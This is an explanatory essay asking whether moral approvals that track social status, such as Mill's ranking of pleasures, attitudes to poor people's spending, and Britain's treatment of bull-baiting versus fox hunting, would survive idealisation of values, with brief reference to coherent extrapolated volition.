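# Do moral values that come from social status deserve to be kept?

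## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

People usually judge a pleasure or a cruelty partly by who takes part in it. Many think better of someone who spends an evening at the opera than of someone who spends it at a slot machine, even if both enjoy themselves equally. They may accept a killing as justice if a respected official orders it, but call the same killing murder if a vagrant commits it. Such judgements depend partly on status, which is a person's or group's standing in the eyes of others and brings deference and influence. Because societies admire different things, some people conclude that these judgements are accidents of culture that nobody should keep after careful thought. Others reply that the same reasoning would require giving up kindness too.

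The dispute belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral claims are and what could make them true. It also matters in practice because anyone who plans for people's long-term good has to decide which of those people's current values to respect and which to treat as mistakes. Some of the literature comes from writers who asked what a very powerful AI should aim at.

Status comes in two forms. Prestige is status that people freely give to those they admire or think worth learning from. Dominance is status that someone gets by force or the threat of it. A celebrated surgeon has prestige on her ward, a gang leader has dominance on his street, and a Roman emperor could have both. Praise for a tyrant is weak evidence of what people value, because they may only be afraid of him, whereas people who praise someone they admire usually mean it. In this report, a status-dependent value is a moral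 approval or disapproval that would change if the status of the people or practices involved changed.

Three values make useful test cases because most readers would defend some of them much more strongly than others. One is the approval of staged killing in the Roman arena. For centuries, crowds watched gladiators, condemned prisoners and animals die in shows that emperors and magistrates paid for, and many spectators thought this was proper entertainment. Almost nobody thinks so now. Historians would have to determine how far the Romans' approval depended on the victims' low status.

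Another example is ranking learned pleasures, such as poetry or chamber music, above simple ones, such as sweets or sunbathing. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of this ranking in the nineteenth century, calling the two kinds "higher" and "lower" pleasures. The ranking still shapes policy. The Prindle Institute's *The Higher and Lower Pleasures of the French Culture Pass* discusses a French scheme that gave each 18-year-old €300 to spend within two years on things such as plays, museums, books and classes. A state that sets money aside for culture rather than for enjoyment in general ranks cultural pleasures above others, whatever its reasons.

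The remaining test case is concern for the suffering of strangers. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a man called Denny who is inclined to buy a grand piano with $10,000, though he knows that giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation would probably save several lives. If Denny vividly pictured what saving those lives means, he would want to donate the money. Most readers would call that an improvement. But people admire donors, so concern for strangers could also come partly from status.

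### The argument in steps

1. Approval of certain pleasures and certain cruelties follows the status of the people who take part in them.
2. What earns status varies between cultures, for reasons unrelated to moral worth.
3. So these approvals are culturally contingent: a society could easily have held different ones.
4. Idealisation, the improvement of a person's values through fuller information, clearer thought and more reflection, should remove whatever is merely contingent.
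5. So idealised values would not include these approvals, and people should not keep them.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about human beings, and evidence could refute them. The argument depends heavily on the words "for reasons unrelated to moral worth". If a society admired people only for being brave and fair, its approvals would follow status, but they would also indirectly follow merit, and nobody would have reason to drop them. Step 4 is a claim about what counts as an improvement, which no survey or experiment could settle. The conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that a person's idealised values determine which values that person should keep.

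*Wireheading Done Right* contains a small version of the same reasoning. The post defends "wireheads", beings who have altered their own reward systems to be happy all the time. It calls hedonism, the view that pleasure is what matters, a low-status philosophy at present, and suggests that this may be only because opposing it makes a person look sophisticated. The post gives no evidence for this conjecture about motives. Even if the conjecture is correct, it removes one reason for looking down on simple pleasures without giving any reason to think hedonism is true.

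Critics object that the argument proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something clearly false or unacceptable. For example, the reasoning applies to concern for strangers as well as to the arena. Some circles admire people who give to distant strangers, while others admire generosity only within the clan, and a different history could have left everyone in the clan-minded group. If that is enough to condemn the arena, it is also enough to condemn concern for strangers and belief in equality.

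The value people place on reflection also comes from social status. Many people who value careful reflection learned to do so among others who admired it, and many societies have admired obedience to tradition instead. Someone who rejects reflection for this reason has no way left to idealise, so they lose step 4 along with the values it was meant to remove.

This kind of objection shows that the argument has a flaw, but not which step is wrong. A defender could deny that kindness depends on status in the way that approval of the arena did, or could narrow step 4 so that idealisation removes only some contingent values. To make either reply, the defender would need to explain more exactly what it means for a value to depend on status.

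### Five ways to depend on status

The phrase "follows status" in step 1 covers at least five relations. A simple test for four of them is to change one person's standing or one fact about who is watching, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the approval changes.

- *The standing of the person who acts.* A spectator cheers when a magistrate orders a death and would be appalled if a shopkeeper ordered the same one. The deed and the victim are the same in both cases.
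- *The standing of the person affected.* The spectator accepts the death of a slave and would protest at the death of a senator who had done the same things.
- *The standing of the people one copies.* A provincial family takes up the games because the governor's circle enjoys them. Carlsmith's example is Betty, who feels passionately about a cause and would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. Had Beatrice cared about something else, so would Betty.
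- *What the act displays about the actor.* Knowing difficult poetry displays an education, and a large gift displays wealth as well as a good heart. Onlookers approve of the act for the sake of the quality it seems to reveal, and they may lose interest once anybody can perform it.
- *The desire for status itself.* This is a want, and it need not involve approving or disapproving of anything. The same person might pursue it through military triumphs in Rome and through humility in a monastery.

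People can admire someone for a quality that person doesn't have. *Intellectual Virtue Signalling* discusses people who advertise supposed intellectual virtues to gain status. As a rough guide, they can be recognized by their lack of relevant expertise and their rush to give opinions on each newly fashionable topic. The article argues that this does more harm than moral virtue signalling because it draws attention away from real experts. Those who admire such people are right to admire knowledge but wrong about who has it, and that mistake is not a good reason to stop admiring knowledge.

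These relations call for separate evidence. An experiment in which people imitate a prestigious model does not test whether they would forgive a powerful man's cruelty. The relations also differ in how easily a person can correct them. Someone who excuses the magistrate and condemns the shopkeeper is treating like cases differently by any standard that ignores rank, and can often see this once the two are swapped. Copying need not involve any inconsistency. A woman who began listening to string quartets because her teachers did may still love them long after she has stopped caring what her teachers think. Her taste is then no longer a status-dependent value by the definition above, although the objection that it came from status would still apply.

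Carlsmith sometimes pictures his idealised self as a "ghost" that floats free of his body and can look anywhere in space and time. In the discussion beneath his essay, Wei Dai noted that people use morality to cooperate, to attack rivals and to gain status. He asked whether the ghost would inherit the desire for status, and how that would affect its thinking. Carlsmith answered that the ghost starts out valuing status as much as he does, but it lives outside society and cannot win status in the normal ways. Looking at the world as a whole also tends to weaken its interest in how Carlsmith in particular is doing. Dai replied that he saw no reason to imagine his own idealised self like that unless some moral fact required it. This matters for step 4 because placing the ideal self outside society already removes much of the influence of status on its values, and that choice needs to be justified.

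### What contingency means

A value is culturally contingent if a society could easily have held a different one if its history had gone differently. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes a similar claim about a single person. In other circumstances, a forager who wants to kill many animals and win the best mates might have become a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. The post concludes that there is no set of values that a person "really" has.

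Commenters resisted that conclusion. One pointed out that a fact can depend on many circumstances and still be definite, though harder to state. Another doubted that the two lives differ as deeply as they seem to, since the mathematician may also want the status that comes with publishing a result. On that reading, circumstances determined what earned admiration but didn't change the wish for it.

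Variation between cultures is neither sufficient nor necessary for contingency. Desert peoples may have strict rules about sharing water that river peoples lack, but almost any history in that desert might have produced similar rules, so they are hardly an accident. Most of the world now keeps a seven-day week, although nothing in nature prevented a week of eight or ten days. A moral rule could likewise be universal today because one empire or religion happened to spread it. Nobody can rerun history, so observed variation remains the main evidence for contingency, but anyone who infers from it that a culture could easily have been otherwise must explain why cultures differ.

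The word "easily" also matters, because any value would have been different if enough of the past had changed. Carlsmith remarks that a different course of evolution could have produced wildly different creatures. If that much change counts, every value is contingent and step 4 removes them all. Contingency also depends on how one describes the value. Carlsmith notes that people raised elsewhere would have grown attached to a different hometown or family. Attachment to a particular town is therefore much more accidental than the disposition to become attached to some town. Similarly, a society may rank opera above puppet shows by chance, even if it is no accident that it ranks skilled pleasures above easy ones.

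### What idealisation means

Idealised values are what a person or group would value after certain improvements, and writers disagree about which improvements count. Carlsmith's examples include full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, long reflection and argument, consistency, greater intelligence and empathy, and the removal of biases and of attitudes the person does not endorse. Some of these only correct mistakes about means. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, and would stop caring in that way if he learned that the puppy was an unconscious robot. Others change the person's ends, as when Betty gives up her cause. Carlsmith's list does not include the removal of contingent attitudes, so a defender of step 4 must show either that contingency is a kind of bias or that people would disown an attitude on learning that it was contingent. Betty would disown hers, but someone else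 who learned the same thing about herself might feel grateful to Beatrice and carry on with the cause.

Idealising subjectivism is the view that what you should value is fixed by what an idealised version of you would value. The words "and because" in Carlsmith's definition separate it from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist can also treat an idealised self's views as good evidence of the truth, and can then ask whether status led that self astray. For the subjectivist, the idealised self's attitudes make things valuable, so there is no independent truth for status to obscure, and the outcome is decided by which improvements are used to idealise the person. Carlsmith doubts that any one choice of improvements has special authority.

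Coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to all of humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a powerful AI should aim to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster and more clearly. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without getting him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. The proposal also considers what people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together. The AI would then act where the resulting wishes agree. Agreement is not decided by majority vote, since a strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent.

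Yudkowsky named three things that make such a projection less reliable: "spread", when the result is unpredictable; "muddle", when the person's wishes contradict each other; and "distance", when the result would be hard to explain to the person as he is now. He wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about.

One of Yudkowsky's cases comes close to the question of status. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve must be stopped from hurting people, but in fact Fred hates Steve and has made up the rest. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, only partly because of the decision's bad origin. Fred also already believes that hatred never justifies killing, hopes to outgrow his hatred, and would be horrified at his earlier self if he hated less. A Roman spectator who learned that he enjoyed the killings only because the victims were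 slaves would be in Fred's position if he already believed that rank should not affect whose death matters. If he believed that it should, the discovery alone would give him no reason to change his mind.

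## Do people approve of pleasures because of who enjoys them?

Step 1 of the argument is that approval of a pleasure follows the standing of the people who enjoy it. The ranking of learned pleasures above simple ones is a good first case, because Mill, its most famous defender, relied openly on a particular group of people to establish it. In *Utilitarianism*, he proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all of those who know both decidedly prefer, as long as they don't prefer it because they feel they morally ought to. If they would keep that pleasure even though it brought them more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, Mill counted it as higher in quality and not just greater in amount.

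Mill thought the result was beyond question. He wrote that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool was more satisfied with life. If the people who know both pleasures disagree, the majority of them decides, and people who know only one have no say. Mill saw nothing odd in this, because finding out which of two pains is worse also requires asking people who have felt both.

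### Who are the competent judges?

In Mill's England, few people could compare Greek poetry with comic songs. Most who could had been to expensive schools, where their teachers praised the poetry, and they knew what their friends would think of them if they preferred the songs. So they may have learned to prefer the poetry because people of their class did. Mill's test excludes preferences that come from moral duty, but not those that come from fear of embarrassment.

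Mill noticed that something other than enjoyment influenced the judges' choice. He considered pride, the love of independence and the love of power as explanations, and settled on "a sense of dignity". He wrote that a person of higher faculties can never really wish to sink into "a lower grade of existence". This is close to saying that the judges care about rank. Someone may refuse to become a fool because of what it would be like to be one or because of what people think of fools, and we can't tell which from the refusal alone.

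A well-known thought experiment has the same weakness. Crisp (1997), in *Routledge philosophy guidebook to Mill on utilitarianism*, asks the reader to choose between the life of the composer Haydn and the life of an oyster that feels only mild pleasure but can live as long as one likes. Most people pick Haydn, however long the oyster lives. But Haydn, unlike the oyster, was also successful and honoured, which may influence their choice. An obscure composer whose neighbours thought him a nuisance would make a cleaner comparison.

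Mill's defenders can reply that the judges have experience other people lack. A listener who has learned to follow a fugue hears how several melodies fit together where a newcomer hears a blur, so the newcomer's boredom is poor evidence of how much pleasure fugues can give. The judges also know the simpler pleasures, since nearly everyone has eaten sweets and lain in the sun, while most people have never read Greek.

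This reply works better for some simple pleasures than for others. A professor who once spent ten minutes at a slot machine doesn't know what a regular gets from an evening there, which may include company and a familiar routine. The professor therefore doesn't meet Mill's standard, which requires judges to be equally able to appreciate both pleasures.

Class also comes into Mill's account of why some people drop the higher pleasures after tasting them. He thought the capacity for nobler feelings soon dies in most young people if their "position in life" gives them no chance to exercise it. They then take up inferior pleasures because they can get no others, or can no longer enjoy any others. This is a sympathetic account of what poverty does to people, and Mill believed that every child in a civilised country could have enough education to enjoy art and history. But it makes his test very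 hard for the higher pleasures to fail, because if a man who once loved poetry now prefers cards, Mill can always say that he has lost the capacity for poetry. To avoid this, we would need to measure the capacity separately, perhaps by checking whether the man can still tell a good poem from a clumsy imitation.

People from outside the educated class who took up learned pleasures give better evidence of whether those pleasures appeal apart from status. Miners in south Wales paid for libraries out of their own wages, and many of them read serious books without a teacher requiring it. Status could still have played a part, since their fellow miners may have respected them for reading, but it was not the status of the rich. The books evidently had something to offer readers who had not grown up with them.

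Brain research gives little support to ranking intellectual pleasures above others. Food, sex, drugs, music, art and the sight of friends all activate overlapping reward networks, and researchers have so far found no separate network for intellectual pleasure. People can also easily say whether they enjoyed a concert more than a cold drink, which suggests that they compare the two on a common scale. These findings count against the idea that poetry feels pleasant in a special way, but less against the idea that reading a poem is worth more as a whole experience, because thought and pleasure together may be worth more than pleasure alone. Even if the ranking is a mistake, it doesn't follow that status caused it.

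### Does taste follow class?

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu made the fullest case that people approve of pleasures because of who enjoys them. His book *Distinction* (1984) describes how the classes set themselves apart from one another by their attitudes to art and beauty. It draws on surveys of 1,217 people that he and his colleagues carried out in France in the 1960s. They asked about music, painting, furniture, food and much else, including which subjects, such as a sunset, a cabbage or a car crash, would make a beautiful photograph.

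Bourdieu analysed the answers with correspondence analysis, a statistical technique that draws a map on which people who answered alike lie close together, and could then see where each occupation fell. *Cultural capital today*, by Prieur, Rosenlund and Skjott-Larsen, summarises his theory that a person's place depends chiefly on how much "capital" the person has in total and on its mix of money and cultural capital. Cultural capital is roughly education and ease with the culture that educated people value. A factory owner and a university teacher may both rank high, but they have different mixes of capital and different tastes.

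Bourdieu reports that 52.9 per cent of members of the professions came from what he calls the dominant class, meaning families already in the professions or senior management. He contrasts them with office workers, who had few qualifications, bought little, and spent much of their time on home improvement. If most competent judges grew up in such professional or managerial families, Mill's critics have a point. But nearly half of the members of the professions came from other backgrounds, and a follower of Mill would want to hear from them, since many must have first enjoyed themselves in other ways.

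The surveys show that class and taste are correlated, but not that anyone approves of Bach *because* lawyers listen to him. Lawyers may listen to Bach because they had piano lessons and can afford the tickets, as Mill would expect. Access matters too. In a comparison of European countries, class and education strongly predicted who consumed highbrow culture, but so did its availability.

Changes over time are more revealing, because the music people admire can change while the music itself stays the same. The sociologist Richard Peterson compared American surveys from 1982 and 1992 and found that lovers of opera and classical music had come to like more of the popular genres as well. He called them omnivores. On this account, educated people now show good taste by liking many kinds of music, from string quartets to bluegrass, and someone who likes only opera may look stuffy. But taste is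 still partly tied to class, as a British survey of 1,564 people in 2003–04 found that tastes cluster.

Bluegrass did not become a deeper pleasure in those ten years. If it became more respectable when educated people took it up, that is what step 1 predicts. But cheaper recordings could also explain the change, since people who once had to choose between genres could now try them all. Liking more kinds of music also doesn't mean ranking them as equals, since someone may enjoy bluegrass and still believe that Bach is the greater achievement. So the evidence on taste supports a link with status but does not show how much of the ranking would remain without it.

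### Why do people disapprove when the poor enjoy themselves?

Experiments can go further by varying who enjoys the pleasure. Hagerty and Barasz (2020), in *Inequality in socially permissible consumption*, ran eleven experiments with 4,179 participants and registered their plans in advance. Warren (2020), in *Why are we so quick to scrutinise how low-income families spend*, describes the experiments. In one, participants read about Joe, who had won a $200 gift card and spent it on a flat-screen television. Some read that Joe had a low-paying job and others that he had a high-paying one. They then rated statements about, for example, whether he had made a responsible decision and whether he deserved what he bought.

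Participants thought the television was less permissible for the poor Joe than for the rich Joe or for a Joe whose income they didn't know. They therefore seem to have judged Joe more harshly for being poor, rather than more leniently for being rich. The same pattern held when a mother bought the more expensive of two car seats, and for almost all of 20 goods and services.

Cost is an obvious explanation, since a poor man has more urgent uses for $200, even if he won it. Hagerty and Barasz thought it was only part of the explanation, and asked participants what people need. Participants rated 17 of 20 features of a house, including a safe neighbourhood and a nearby hospital, as more necessary for a rich family than for a poor one. Cost can't easily explain these ratings, since the question was about need, not what the family could pay. Harm and self-control don't explain them either. However,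 "necessary" is ambiguous. Some participants may have taken it to mean what a family would insist on before buying, and rich families do insist on more.

In another experiment, participants chose between giving someone a $100 grocery voucher and a $200 electronics voucher. Only a quarter gave the electronics voucher to a poor person, while more than half gave it to a rich person, so on average the rich person got a more valuable voucher. Participants who chose groceries for the poor person may have worried that the person was short of food, but they still decided for them that groceries at half the value were better. Fewer participants made that decision for a rich person.

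Judgments about self-control also explain part of the disapproval. In *The Hedonic Penalty in Supporting Low-Income Consumers' Needs*, Rafieian, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) found that when a poor person bought something for pleasure rather than use, people were more likely to blame that person's money troubles on personal failings. They were then less willing to support government help for such people. They were also less willing to hire a poor candidate who had spent money on pleasure than an equally qualified one who had bought something useful. An employer has no stake in how a candidate spends her savings, so participants presumably treated the purchase as a clue to her character. The penalty shrank when the researchers reminded people that the need for pleasure is common and important, which suggests that the penalty rests partly on a view about what the poor need and can be corrected.

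PsyPost reported on research in which people saw welfare recipients as immoral for buying ethical products. It would be strange to object to the products themselves. The buyers' low social status could explain the reaction, but so could the thought that taxpayers were covering the extra cost.

The same double standard seems to hold for luxuries. *Who is Allowed to Conspicuously Consume* (Gheorghita, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, reports four online studies with 1,005 American adults. Participants found purchases more acceptable when the buyer had high socioeconomic status, whatever the purchase was. But they thought it generally permissible for poorer people to buy luxuries too, with or without an excuse, so the difference was one of degree. Although the buyer's status affected their judgments, they most disliked people, rich or poor, buying something to seem of higher status than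 they were.

High position does not always protect people from blame for their pleasures. *Vulgar things* (Huigen, 2025) describes public anger in South Africa at politicians who show off luxury brands. The anger is strongest during national crises and when people think the politicians are hypocrites or suspect that stolen money paid for the goods. Harm explains this anger much better than a simple rule that the powerful may enjoy what they like, since the complaint is largely about theft. A defender of step 1 could reply that these politicians have power without prestige, and that only prestige makes a pleasure respectable. That may be right, but then experiments that vary income do not measure the kind of status that matters.

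### Was temperance about drink or about drinkers?

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield argued that the American temperance movement's fight against alcohol in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries was really about the people who enjoyed drinking. The political scientist Dennis Chong sets out this theory and then attacks it in *Values Versus Interests in the Explanation of Social Conflict* (1996). In Gusfield's view, traditional and newer groups were fighting over whose habits would count as respectable. He wrote that an issue becomes one of status when its practical consequences matter less than the prestige it confers. A law against drinking therefore settled "whose culture is to be granted legitimacy", in addition to any effect it had on alcohol sales.

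This would explain why the campaigners wanted a law when they could have stayed sober themselves. If they wanted public recognition above all, we would also expect them to have been fairly content with a ban that nobody enforced, and people who wanted less drunkenness to have been furious.

Chong's main objection is that status can't be separated from more practical interests. Groups that the law treats as inferior suffer more prejudice, which makes them more likely to face discrimination when they look for jobs and housing. So people have good material reasons to care which habits the government honours. He also complains that theories of this sort don't explain the most important thing, which is why anyone should care about a symbol that brings no other benefit. These objections still leave status in the explanation, as one of the things that people rationally compete for, along with money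 and power. A group that stood to gain all three would probably not be pursuing only one.

A simpler objection is that drink did a great deal of damage. Men drank their wages, beat their wives and fell into machinery, so people who didn't care about the drinkers' customs could still have wanted the saloons closed. Hostility to drink also sometimes came from within the drinkers' own group. In the 1840s, Father Theobald Mathew persuaded huge numbers of his fellow Irish Catholics to give up alcohol, and Irish Catholics were among those whose drinking American Protestants later complained about.

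Harm and self-control explain why there was a movement against alcohol and not against tea. Gusfield's theory better explains why the dispute between groups became so bitter and compromise so hard. But those are claims about the politics of temperance, and they would not show that an individual campaigner's disapproval depended on who was drinking, unless she was more lenient towards wine at her own minister's table than towards beer in an immigrant's saloon.

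### Do people look down on bliss because of addicts?

Many people recoil from the idea of stimulating the brain directly to produce constant happiness. A hedonist might say that they are really recoiling from drug addicts, who have very low status almost everywhere. If surgeons and judges stimulated their brains this way and addicts didn't, perhaps the rest of us would admire the practice.

Modern drug addicts can't be the original cause of contempt for hedonism, which is much older. Mill noted that critics compared the followers of Epicurus, the ancient Greek philosopher of pleasure, to pigs "at a very early period". This partly supports the status explanation, since calling a pleasure fit for pigs is an attempt to lower its standing by associating it with those who enjoy it. Mill replied that humans are capable of pleasures that pigs are not, so he kept pleasure as the goal and accepted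 that pigs rank low.

Concerns about harm and self-control are a strong alternative to status as an explanation for why people disapprove of some pleasures. *Wireheading Done Right* defends permanent happiness but lists many ways that pursuing it can go wrong. Drugs that produce euphoria work less well each time, and users tend to feel the opposite of euphoria afterwards. Electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres apparently avoid both problems, but mice with such electrodes press the button continually and neglect food and sleep. Some people with electrodes also neglect their children and other duties, though people who already feel well can usually leave the button alone. Anyone who knew these facts would have reason to be wary of such pleasures, whatever they thought of addicts.

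Even if the device were safe and cheap, and the user could stop at any time, many people would refuse to spend their lives on it. The philosopher Robert Nozick used an imaginary machine that can supply any experience to argue that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. We want to have friends, not just the feeling of having them. A machine could make a woman delight in knowing chemistry without teaching her any, and she might reasonably feel cheated.

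These explanations lead to different predictions. If people mainly object to losing touch with reality, they should be more willing to use the machine when it lets them keep their memories and meet other real people inside it. Some people who have thought about such machines say this would change their minds, and their reason has nothing to do with addicts. If people mainly want to look sophisticated, as *Wireheading Done Right* suggests of hedonism's opponents, they should be more willing to accept the machine when nobody will learn their answer. If they dislike it because addicts have low status, they should dislike it less after hearing that respected people use it. People may also refuse simply because they are attached to the life they have, which is neither snobbery nor a considered view about what matters.

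### Holding the pleasure fixed

The earlier test, which changes only one person's standing, can separate the effect of status from other explanations if the experimenter also changes other details, one at a time. Suppose each participant reads one version of a story about someone who spends an hour every evening using a harmless device that produces mild bliss.

| What changes in the story | What a change in approval would support |
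|---|---|
| How much others respect the user, with income the same | Status |
| Who pays, and what else the money could have bought | Cost |
| Whether the user's children go without attention | Harm |
| Whether the user can easily stop | Self-control |
| Whether the bliss comes from real events in the user's life | Valuing more than experience |

To test whether respect affects approval, experiments have to vary it separately from income, and most existing experiments on purchases don't. A useful experiment would compare a badly paid nurse with a well-paid debt collector. If people excuse a purchase by the nurse but disapprove of the same purchase by the debt collector, then prestige explains the effect that researchers had attributed to wealth.

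Even this comparison could mislead, because participants may assume that a surgeon can stop whenever she likes and that an unemployed man can't. The experimenter should therefore tell them that both can stop, and check that they believe it. If the difference in approval then disappears, participants were using status as a clue to self-control, perhaps an unfair one. If it remains, their approval depends on status itself, which makes it the kind of status-dependent value the argument is about.

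Mill's judges need a different experiment, because the doubt about them is how they acquired their tastes. Researchers could teach the same unfamiliar music to two groups of beginners, telling one group that professors love it and the other that lorry drivers do, and ask both groups some years later whether they still want to hear it. This would be more useful than changing who listens to the quartet, which would show only whether the judges are snobs about other listeners.

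## Do people excuse cruelty because of who commits it and who suffers it?

Step 1 of the argument covers cruelties as well as pleasures. A cruelty has a victim, so whether people approve of it can depend on the victim's status as well as the perpetrator's. Past societies often punished one cruelty and permitted another that hurt just as much. It is harder to show that status made the difference, because those who drew the distinction usually gave some other reason.

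### Why did Britain ban bull-baiting long before fox hunting?

Bull-baiting meant tying a bull to a stake and setting dogs on it in front of a crowd, which by 1800 was mostly working people. In April that year, Sir William Pulteney asked the House of Commons to ban the practice. William Windham, a cabinet minister, opposed him in a speech that appears in Windham and Huskisson's *Select Speeches of the Right Honourable William Windham*. He admitted that the bull had no choice, but asked why only the butcher should lose his amusement when gentlemen who went shooting left many birds wounded and hunters rode their horses beyond their strength. The Commons rejected the bill by 43 votes to 41.

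Another bill against bull-baiting failed in 1802, by 64 votes to 51. Windham told the House that all ranks had enjoyed the sport under Elizabeth I, and that the upper classes had since turned to hunting. If he was right, respectable opinion turned against bull-baiting as its followers came increasingly from the lower ranks, though the bull suffered as much as ever. But the upper classes may have given it up because they had begun to find it cruel. Windham's account may also be unreliable, since he was trying to win a vote and claimed in the same speech that experienced bulls enjoyed the contest.

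He also had political reasons for defending the sport, since he believed that bull-baiters stayed out of radical clubs. He was less keen on working people who read, and doubted whether anyone should encourage tradesmen to seek literary fame. The labouring poet Robert Bloomfield, whom he had used as his example, wrote in *Letter 88* that the poor had "very little cause to thank him".

An article of January 1809 in Sydney Smith's *Essays* attacks the Society for the Suppression of Vice, a private body that prosecuted people for offences such as bear-baiting. Smith, a clergyman and humorist, described several cruelties without naming them, including riding a horse until it drops so that dogs can tear another animal to pieces, and putting a live animal into hot water. He then revealed that these were hunting and boiling lobsters. His list also included angling, and the Society's president owned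 an excellent trout stream. Smith proposed renaming the Society as one for suppressing the vices of people with less than £500 a year.

Smith's list works like the earlier test of changing only one person's standing, because his readers had to judge each act before they knew who did it. Smith also thought that a gentleman who acted against his friends' vices would lose his place in good company, so some of the Society's members may have disliked hunting and kept quiet. Their willingness to prosecute would then have depended on rank, but their moral approval, which is what step 1 is about, would not.

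Later in 1809 the Commons debated a bill against malicious cruelty to animals. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* records a long speech in which Windham recommended Smith's article. The bill's author had left out wild animals because they did not live under human protection, and Windham asked why that entitled people to torment them. He also described a traveller who threatens not to tip the post-boy driving his hired carriage unless they arrive in time for dinner. The boy whips the horses and could be punished for it, while the traveller sits comfortably inside.

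Windham nevertheless wanted hunting to continue, whereas Smith wrote that the cruelties on his list deserved the law's attention. Both thought the reformers were treating similar cases differently, but Windham used this to defend baiting and Smith used it to condemn hunting. So we can't tell which way to correct a judgement just from discovering that it depends on rank.

If status explains why bull-baiting and fox hunting were treated differently, it was the status of the people taking part, since a bull doesn't rank below a fox. But reformers gave other reasons. According to Hansard, William Smith told the Commons in 1823 that a ban would improve the character of the lower classes, and in 1824 an MP repeated a police report that "the greatest vagabonds in the world" attended animal fights. A crowd around a fighting pit in London may well have been a bigger threat to public order than riders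 scattered across fields. Windham answered the public-order argument by saying that William Wilberforce complained of riots at baitings while ignoring the nine racecourses in the county he represented.

Supporters of both sports also claimed they were useful. The Independent quotes George Canning, a future prime minister, as saying in 1800 that bull-baiting "inspired courage". Hunters could say they killed foxes that would otherwise have eaten lambs and chickens, but Smith and Windham both complained that hunters protected foxes to have something to chase. Property explains hunting's survival better than usefulness does. Landowners decided who could hunt on their land, and many sat in Parliament, so hunting could have survived because its followers had power, whether or not anyone admired them.

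Parliament protected cattle from cruelty in 1822, but judges decided that bulls were not cattle. Hansard records an MP complaining about this in 1828. In an 1825 debate, printed in Hansard's *cruelty to animals bill*, another MP said that anyone who banned bear-baiting would have to stop hunting too. He had visited the bear at the Westminster pit and said it had grown too fat to bait. An Act of 1835 outlawed baiting and the keeping of cockpits. The ban also affected some of the rich, because cockfighting had many aristocratic followers, including an Earl of Derby who bred birds on a huge scale. Fox hunting remained legal in England and Wales for another 170 years, until the Hunting Act 2004 came into force.

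Other items on Smith's list fit the status explanation less well. Angling is still legal even though huge numbers of people with modest incomes enjoy it, so its rich followers can't be the only reason it is allowed. People may feel less for fish than for mammals. Plant Based News' *UK Government Overhauls Animal Welfare Strategy* reports that the government now accepts that boiling lobsters alive is unlawful. This change followed official recognition that lobsters can suffer, and had nothing to do with the rank of the people who eat them.

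The 2004 ban also has more than one explanation. An official inquiry concluded in 2000 that hunting with dogs seriously compromised the fox's welfare. But Peter Bradley, a Labour MP who supported the ban, wrote afterwards that the struggle had also been a class war. If some MPs voted against hunting because they disliked the people who hunted, the hunters' high social position counted against them.

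The dispute has since moved to trail hunting, in which hounds follow an animal-based scent laid in advance. Scotland banned it in 2023 (Plant Based News, *You Can Help End Trail Hunting In England And Wales Today*, 2026), but it was still legal in England and Wales in mid-October 2026. In March, the environment department, Defra, announced that it would consult on how to ban it (*Trail hunting set to be banned*). Its reasons were that hounds can pick up the scent of a real fox and that some hunts may use the trail as a "smokescreen". The consultation closed in June, and ShootingUK reported on 16 October that analysis was continuing (*Corvid trap review to report by April 2027*, 2026).

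Both sides now argue mainly about harm and livelihoods. The League Against Cruel Sports, which wants a ban, says its monitors saw someone lay a trail at only 4 per cent of the meets they attended (Shipton, 2026, *Consultation opens on tightening of fox hunting ban*). In Horse & Hound's *Time to stand up and be counted*, a representative of the hunts replies that they contribute about £100 million a year to the rural economy.

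### Why did Romans enjoy watching people die?

Romans gained standing by paying for public shows. In the third century a landowner called Magerius, in what is now Tunisia, commissioned a mosaic to celebrate a leopard hunt he had sponsored. Its text records that the crowd praised his generosity to the hunters and told him that this was what it meant to be rich and powerful. Politicians knew how well shows raised a sponsor's standing, and in 63 BC Cicero, then consul, carried a law that stopped men from giving gladiator shows in the two years before they stood for office.

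Gladiators were legally disgraced. Free men who hired themselves out as gladiators lost the right to sit on town councils, and in AD 19 the Senate forbade members of senatorial families to appear in the arena. Yet someone at Pompeii scratched on a wall that the gladiator Celadus made the girls sigh, and the Christian writer Tertullian complained that the Romans glorified the gladiators' art while dishonouring the men who practised it. The best gladiators therefore had a kind of prestige for their skill and courage, even though they ranked near the bottom in law. Condemned prisoners, whom the organisers brought in to die, had no rank and were not admired.

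The crowd may have accepted these deaths because the victims had such low standing, but the Romans had often lowered that standing themselves. Fighting for money disgraced a free man, and a court that condemned someone to the beasts first took away his freedom. Even an emperor lost dignity by fighting in the arena. When Commodus did so, the historian Cassius Dio and his fellow senators had to watch, and Dio treats the performance as shameful.

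Educated Romans criticised the shows, though often for reasons other than the killing. After Pompey's games in 55 BC, Cicero asked a friend what pleasure a cultivated man could find in watching a powerful animal tear a weak human, or a spear go through a splendid animal. He sounds bored as well as repelled, and he congratulated his friend for staying at home. He also wrote that the crowd pitied the elephants and felt they had something in common with humans.

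In his *Tusculan Disputations*, Cicero conceded that gladiator shows might be cruel as they were then held. But he thought that in earlier shows, when convicted criminals fought to the death, no sight gave better training in facing pain. He accepted the killing because of the victims' guilt rather than their rank, although in the same passage he calls gladiators ruined men or barbarians.

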